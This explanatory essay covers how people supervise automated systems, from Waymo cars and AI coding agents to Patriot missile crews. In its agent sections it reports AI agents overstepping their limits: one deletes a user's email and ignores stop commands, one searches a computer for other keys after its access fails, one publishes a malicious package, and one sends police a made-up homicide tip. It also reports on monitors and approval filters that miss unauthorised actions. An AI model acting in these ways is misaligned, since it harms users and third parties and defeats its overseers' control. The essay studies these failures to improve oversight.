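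On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm before crossing. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests surged, staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

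Each car's request was reasonable on its own. When only a few cars were on the road, asking a person about an unusual junction took little staff time and added some safety. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its service and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. The requests also had a single cause, so they came at the same time, and staffing for an average day could not cover them. Fleets face the same problem during floods, large public events and mobile network failures, and network failures could also cut the cars off from the staff.

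Hiring enough people for the busiest hour would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year. It is cheaper to apply one person's judgement to many cars. Someone who has confirmed with the electricity company that a district has no power can tell every car there to treat the traffic signals as dark, instead of answering thousands of separate requests. Waymo announced a change of this kind after the power cut, giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross intersections more decisively. A shared instruction needs more careful checking than an answer to one car, because a mistake would affect the whole fleet at once.

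The operator can also reduce demand by not accepting passengers once the queue starts to grow and by sending cars out of the affected area, and it can answer cars that block a junction before those waiting at the kerb. These decisions suit a person who watches the whole fleet, because each car can report its own difficulty but may not detect that hundreds of others have the same one.

Regulators have only begun to deal with remote help. The first version of the new UN rules leaves remote assistance for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The British paper suggests possible requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support does not arrive. The US road safety regulator is also considering guidance on remote assistance and is taking comments until July 2027. Regulators could usefully require a trial in which many cars meet unlit traffic lights at once while the operator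 disconnects its remote staff. Observers could count how many cars clear the road without help and how long the others block it.

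## People supervising AI agents that write code and use computers

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools. To fix a bug, for example, it runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, chooses its next step, and repeats until the task appears finished. Each cycle may take only seconds, and a long task can need hundreds of them. Many agents request their users' approval even for routine steps, whereas a driverless taxi requests help from its remote staff only when its software is uncertain.

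### Where people enter the loop

A user can supervise an agent at five points:

- Before the task, by setting which files, accounts and commands the agent may use.
- At the plan, by discussing and correcting the approach the agent proposes.
- At each action, by approving or refusing it.
- During the work, by watching and interrupting.
- At the end, by reviewing the result.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least once a week. All saw a need to limit their agents. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others left the default settings alone. Many put a lot of effort into the plan, splitting the work into small pieces they could test separately, and some wrote the most important lines themselves.

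Hardly anyone watched an agent live, probably because small tasks finish quickly. Developers who noticed trouble relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts, such as skimming the code, treating passed tests as proof that it was correct, or checking the agent's plan and assuming the code followed it. They also trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

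Dhanorkar and her co-authors regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is reasonable for a prototype, but the agent writes both the plan and the summary, so neither is independent evidence of what it did. The users interviewed were also unusually well placed, since 12 of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

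### Checks that could not expose the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes when its code passes automatic checks. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment describing it. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, and were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

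Participants readily spotted the visible defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were almost as confident in these tasks as in those where they had fixed the defect.

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far each participant got towards a useful test of this kind, and their counts show where the 43 failures occurred:

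| What went wrong | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Ran only general checks, such as the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, participants did nothing that could have exposed the defect, yet in 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than the required checks. An employer who recorded only whether reviewers ran extra tests would have counted nearly all of them as careful. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* also ran a check that could not expose the error, because it compared two estimates that were bound to agree.

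Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, partly because the repair itself takes time. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), which fits with reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate success from failure.

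Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so programming skill seems to prepare people to supervise agents better than practice at delegating code to them.

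Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them their first results. They checked about as often but chose better tests. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and one participant began to suspect traps, which a developer at work might not do.

A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on the defects chosen, because success on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

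### Searching an agent's record for errors

Many agents record their steps, with reasons and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people use such records to find errors. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price, so it estimated the price. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

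The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written answer linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the agent's steps, which can be sensible overall and still contain an error such as a wrong price.

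For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display (0.85). Twelve participants are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. But a manager who saw faster reviews and more confident reviewers could easily conclude that oversight had improved.

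A list of assumptions is useful because it shows what the agent looked for and did not find. But in the second study, the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record showed it as complete, even if the agent had not met it. A reviewer can find that kind of error only by checking the source, such as the aquarium's own price list.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve one request after another tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they were willing to disagree when the question seemed worth their attention.

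A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 1% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

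The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers might guard their own projects more closely. But that would not explain why the testers refused less often as a session went on. Too many requests also lead people to turn off the safeguard, as pilots might switch off Auto GCAS after an unnecessary recovery. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.

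Another Anthropic study, summarised by jc-aiwiki, looked at how users' supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They interrupt when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. These users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Supervising this way may suit a typical turn, which lasts 45 seconds, but the longest turns last more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch attentively for that long.

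Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in people's first reviews to 0.79 in their last.

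Better code could explain both trends, since good code needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think habituation is more likely, because approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. If the agents had simply improved, even new reviewers should have approved more as the months passed. Approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the researchers had no measure of the code's quality, and some reviewers may have learned which changes an agent usually gets right, which would be calibrated trust rather than fatigue.

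### Sending only high-stakes actions to a person

Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and 1% of the actions are harmful. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions lets one through each day, or about 250 in a working year. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing takes an hour and 40 minutes a day.

An automatic filter could send the reviewer only the actions that look dangerous. Claude Code has one that errs on the side of caution. In Anthropic's tests it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Applied to the example, it would send on about 17 harmless actions and nearly both harmful ones. The reviewer could then spend more than five minutes on each:

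| Arrangement | Actions reviewed | Harmful ones the reviewer catches | Harmful actions that get through each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 200 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Review flagged actions | 19 | 50% | 1.1 |
| Review flagged actions | 19 | 80% | 0.5 |

Reducing the number of requests does not by itself make the system safer, because the reviewer has to catch at least 54% of the harmful actions that arrive to make up for those the filter misses. That seems achievable with ten times as long for each decision and one request in ten being harmful instead of one in a hundred, but only if the reviewer spends the extra time checking.

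Actions that skip review should be easy to reverse. Anthropic uses this principle in auto mode, which replaces most human approvals with automatic ones. The agent can read files without review. It can also edit files inside its project, because the user can restore earlier versions through version control. Other actions go through a cautious filter, and a slower check re-examines whatever it flags. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

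The slower check reduces false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it lets through 17% of dangerous actions instead of 6.6%. Neither check receives the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one cannot influence the result.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from Anthropic's experiment. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so asking them as well would have added very little. This is strong evidence against routine approval by tired people. It is weaker evidence that the automatic check is enough, because Anthropic sells the product and the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

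Auto mode did much worse in a harder test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, failing to block 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. Some of those were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows by design, but it still missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that it did check.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automatic check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies of the code on their own computer, but the agent might delete the shared ones too. The software can only guess what the user meant, so asking them about the scope of a request is a good use of their time. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

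### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A company that relies on human reviewers needs to know what share of errors they catch. It can't calculate this from the errors they report, because it doesn't know how many they missed. It can with a seeded-error test, like the one with AI-trained physicians, because it knows how many errors it planted.

The result also helps estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real ones in the same month. If real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real errors, and about 20 got through.

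That assumption is often wrong. In the Python experiment, a test using only the easiest silent defect would have made reviewers look nine times as good as a test using only the hardest. Planted errors should therefore resemble past incidents and vary in difficulty. The test also needs enough of them, because a reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true catch rate between about 27% and 73%. Even with 50 out of 100, the range is 40% to 60%. A company can measure a whole team fairly quickly, but it should wait for more results before judging one person.

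The planted errors must do no harm if someone approves them. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw. A company that plants defects in code has to keep a list of them and remove them before release.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends such tests, which it calls "canaries", and suggests that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The paper also warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may misuse the data. If pay depends on the score, reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors and look less carefully for real ones. It is better to tell reviewers soon afterwards what they missed, since participants in the Python experiment chose better checks after seeing their results.

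### Stopping an agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had to run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a small computer at her home or office. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it started deleting emails when she connected it to her real, larger inbox.

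Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on until she ended the program on the computer. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the whole inbox. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), her instruction to wait had disappeared during "compaction", in which an agent condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for new material.

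This failure probably did not occur during her weeks of testing, because a small inbox gives an agent less to condense. The limit on deleting was also only a sentence in the conversation. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete, losing that sentence would have done no damage. Her stop commands were also only messages, sent to an agent that was already ignoring her instructions. A stop button should act on the program that runs the agent and work from wherever the user is.

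Ending the program is only one way to retake control, and each way can leave something behind:

| Step | Effect | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent takes no new steps but keeps its place | Commands that are already running |
| Stop | The agent's program ends | Half-finished work and scheduled jobs |
| Revoke credentials | The agent's passwords and keys no longer work | Copied data and access through other accounts |
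| Undo | Someone restores the earlier state | Effects on people and systems outside |

Revoking credentials matters because an agent may have started jobs that keep running after it stops. But revoking one key may not be enough. Anthropic recorded a case in which an agent's access failed during a task and it searched the computer for other keys instead of asking. The person in charge therefore needs to list every account the agent could reach before anything goes wrong.

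### Half-finished and irreversible actions

Stopping an agent immediately can also do damage. Suppose an agent is changing the password of a database that four programs use, and it changes the password first, then updates the programs one at a time. If someone stops it after two updates, the other two programs can no longer reach the database. Either finishing the updates or restoring the old password everywhere would be safer than stopping partway. The 737 MAX crews similarly needed to trim the aircraft before cutting power to the trim motor.

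Designers can reduce this risk by having the agent make all its changes in a copy, then switch to the copy in one step. Where that isn't possible, the agent can record how to reverse each step before taking it. A user could then stop the agent at the next safe point if it is slow or confused, or immediately if it is leaking data.

Some of an agent's actions cannot be reversed, even with a good record of them. Version control restores only saved versions, so Anthropic's automatic check now looks for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that would discard it. Emails, payments and published files affect people outside the user's control. Android Authority reports that an Anthropic model published a malicious software package during a test with an accidental live internet connection. Removing the package after about an hour did not undo its effects, because 15 systems had already downloaded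 and run it, and it had exposed a security company's credentials. For such actions, a person's last useful chance to intervene is before the agent acts.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions that its models had taken on live websites. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Associated Press, 2026) describes one that occurred while Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up report of seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

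Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers thought of. For a test on random websites, letting the model read pages but requiring approval before it sent anything would have been safer.

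The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nobody at Anthropic was checking each action, so no one could have stopped the tip before it was sent, and a later review could not retract it. Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

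Anthropic has also built a live monitor that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The monitor checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The model that sent the tip was meant to have internet access, so a monitor with only those targets might have missed the tip.

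The last person with a chance to stop an agent may be outside the company that runs it. In a July 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent proposed harmful code to a public open-source project, and a maintainer refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The maintainer had no stake in the agent's task and could judge the code itself. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier. A company should not rely on strangers for that vigilance, since they have not agreed to supervise its agent and may not know that one is involved.

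### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate their work practise it less, lose track of what the agent is doing and approve its actions more readily, and developers may then train new agents on those approvals. If tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, this training will produce more such summaries, and the new agents' errors will be harder to notice.

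The evidence for this argument is uneven. Bainbridge described the same loss of skill in process plants, and some of the 17 interviewed developers found agents' code hard to understand because they had not written it. But the evidence of lasting decline in skill comes mostly from people's own accounts and from related tasks, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and her co-authors present the training loop as a risk but do not show that it has happened.

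They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents change faster than people can learn their weaknesses. Experienced Claude Code users do interrupt more often, which suggests some adaptation. But in the Python experiment, programming skill helped people find silent defects and familiarity with agents did not. Regular programming without an agent, which Mitchell and her co-authors recommend, is therefore probably better preparation than more hours spent approving an agent's actions.

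The case for fewer checks is based on the same facts about attention. If people refuse only one in seven clearly dangerous commands, more approval requests will mostly add fatigue. Mitchell and her co-authors largely agree, and they recommend letting agents act alone within set limits, grouping related changes into one review, and leaving routine checks to software.

How people will use the time they save remains in dispute. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If the hours for review stay the same, reviewers have 20% less time for each change, and people tire during the final review instead of while answering approval requests. A company that removes approval requests should therefore reserve some of the saved time for reviewing finished work and for programming without an agent. If reviewers then catch fewer planted errors, the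 company should slow the agents down or add reviewers.

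## Patriot missile crews and the training of operators

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and its crews may have a minute or less to decide whether a radar track is an enemy missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but it did most of the target identification. Investigators criticised how the Army had trained the people who supervised it.

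### A Tornado classified as a missile

The fullest public account of the first incident is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile destroyed it.

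The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Its criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered the many such missiles in use around the world. The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight towards them. The battery also queried the jet electronically. A friendly aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should answer such a query automatically, but the battery received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

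The lack of an IFF reply looked like a separate reason to fire, but Patriot also used it to identify hostile missiles. A crew that relied on both the hostile-missile symbol and the missing reply was counting part of the evidence twice.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power supply failure that the cockpit did not display. Aircrews had a procedure for returning without IFF, but this crew did not know they needed it. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

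Other units could have told the crew more about the aircraft around them, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had more information from other units.

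Sources disagree about how much time the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, a period that includes the missile's flight.

With a minute to decide, the crew could have radioed the neighbouring battery or watched the track a little longer. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. With under 10 seconds, the crew could have done little except accept or reject the symbol. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

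US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules but treated those rules as part of the cause. It also criticised the broad criteria, the planning of aircraft routes and the crew's training. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq.

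### An order to get ready

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they added one. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

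On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley says that there was no missile and that radar interference had produced a false track. The interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

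The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from Central Command, in which the crews mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. One battery had reported a missile, and the command centre had marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported one. Each report made the operators more confident in the others.

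The second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. The same interference or classification error could have misled both, much as one faulty GPS unit misled all the officers of the *Royal Majesty*. A report from the aircraft's controllers would have been more useful than one from another Patriot battery.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interception after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation hindsight, and Central Command decided not to discipline anyone. A reprimand would have left in place a design in which an order to prepare could also start an attack. A separate command to fire would have fixed this, as would a clear warning on the console that the next launcher made ready would fire.

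### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, which the Army had sent it to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But US batteries engaged only 11 targets in the whole campaign, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of them.

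Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board estimated that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose they made 2 million observations and the system misclassified one in a million. It would produce two false targets alongside nine real ones, the same proportion as in the war. An operator who knows only that the system is right 999,999 times in a million will trust a "hostile" label far too much.

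The board identified three main weaknesses:

- The encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield.
- Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust it. This suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators, with new software, displays and training to support them. Hawley's 2007 report quotes another of the board's recommendations, that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

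More human control is not always safer. Hawley supports a high degree of automation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators could not check each one in time. Crews therefore need to practise deciding when to rely on automatic mode and when to question it.

### Drills without judgement

Hawley traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. Its engineers adapted the logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to identify. Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode and reduced the training and experience level of its crews.

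Hawley argues that the Army drilled crews in procedures but did not teach them to judge when the system was wrong. Before 2003, training concentrated on certifying crews for duty, and the Army's investigators criticised the "rote drills". Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified some aircraft, but Hawley found that the training courses did not cover this. A crew could therefore carry out every drill correctly without learning to reject a false target. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

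This case history comes from someone who had warned the Army about the problem in 1992, and nobody tested a better-trained crew on the same tracks. The diagnosis is credible, though, because the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training. But better training could not have supplied the missing communications equipment, and a crew that doubted the symbol would still have needed evidence. Hawley also doubts that any training can keep people vigilant through what an Army general called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

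The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But when a unit prepared to test new software in 2005 and 2006, it completed its training events without reaching the performance goals, and friendly-fire errors recurred in the test. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) had already identified several of the weaknesses, including low standards and poor feedback. In 2017, Hawley reported that friendly-fire errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

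Other air defence crews have made similar mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's operators were not adequately trained or proficient, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site.

### A trainer for firing decisions

*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes an attempt to teach judgement directly. Soldiers look at a series of radar pictures with information about each track, choose a response and mark the facts that influenced them. The training program then compares their choices with those of experienced Patriot operators and explains the experts' reasoning.

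Twenty soldiers worked through five modules in a little over two hours on average. Afterwards they rated their skills higher in all 11 areas, but only six of the improvements were statistically significant. As the problems became harder, their scores fell from 76% in the beginners' module to 64% in the intermediate module and just over 50% in the first advanced module.

The self-ratings are weak evidence, because people who have just finished a course may feel more skilled without making better decisions. The program also did not score speed, and none of the participants was one of the commissioned officers who normally make the firing decision. Its scoring treats the experts' consensus as correct, so trainees would learn any mistake the experts shared.

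A questionnaire the soldiers completed beforehand is more informative. More than a decade after the Tornado incident, only six of the 20 said that their Patriot training had always required them to analyse information to counter misclassified tracks, and three said that it never had.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of seeing a system fail from that of being told it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid missed, while the others only heard that failures could happen.

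The participants who had experienced missed faults later monitored the process more carefully and overlooked fewer faults when the aid gave no alarm. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully and were no less likely to follow wrong ones. They had learned to distrust only the part of the aid that had failed.

A 2008 experiment, also with 24 people, tested whether rare failures during training would make people verify an aid's advice. The researchers recorded which plant readings participants opened before accepting a diagnosis and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. Participants who had experienced failures in training checked more. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked little, although incomplete checking did not always lead to an error.

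Training should include each important kind of failure. A Patriot crew that has practised only on cases where the system missed a missile may get better at spotting missiles but no better at noticing a friendly jet that the system shows as a missile. Such practice could even make the crew quicker to fire.

More checking will not prevent every error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that some people followed wrong advice because they did not check enough, some because they looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in, and some because they noticed it but discounted it. Trainees need to open the right screen and also explain what they would expect to see if the machine were wrong.

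Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that automation failures changed people's later use of an aid more strongly than positive experience did. A course full of failures might therefore teach operators to reject a system that is usually right, which could lead a missile crew to let a real missile through. Instructors should mix failures with many sound recommendations, and score trainees on both accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting correct ones.

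The more pessimistic review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. The physicians who followed planted errors after a 20-hour AI course fit this conclusion. The Berlin experiments are slightly more encouraging because experiencing failures changed how people checked, but the experiments were small, the sessions were short and many errors remained. Training can reduce the risk, but designers shouldn't assume that it eliminates it.

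### Pilots who do not know what is coming

Even realistic practice can become a drill if trainees know which fault will come next. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of teaching airline pilots to handle control problems in a simulator. One group practised in a predictable way with little variation, while the other practised similar problems in varied situations without knowing what to expect. Both groups then flew a surprise scenario where they had to apply what they had learned.

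*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* concluded that more effective training requires unpredictable and varied practice, because such practice improved how pilots handled an unexpected situation. A related Delft University account, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, reports that the study involved 21 pilots and that the training was half an hour of flight. It also describes some current training as too predictable and focused on fixed responses, much as investigators described Patriot training.

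The experiment had about ten pilots in each group, so it is better evidence that the method helps than of how much it helps. It also does not show whether the benefit would last until a real emergency months later. The pilots' task also differed from that of the Patriot crews, who had to doubt a plausible label rather than control a faulty aircraft. Simulator training after the 737 MAX crashes gave pilots practice with a particular fault, and Landman's result suggests varying when and how such a fault appears.

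### Which skills fade

Operators may also lose skills they once had. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them, whereas Bainbridge had expected manual skills to fade first.

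The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, including keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. Their performance on these tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. The experiment had no data on the pilots from before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Still, a pilot who practises only smooth hand-flying may be neglecting the skills most needed when data is false.

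The best-known evidence of skill loss with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

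| Examinations | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can develop into cancer. Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier and later patients were comparable, doctors missed adenomas they would have found before in about 39 of the 648 later patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who became used to the AI's highlights were less attentive without them.

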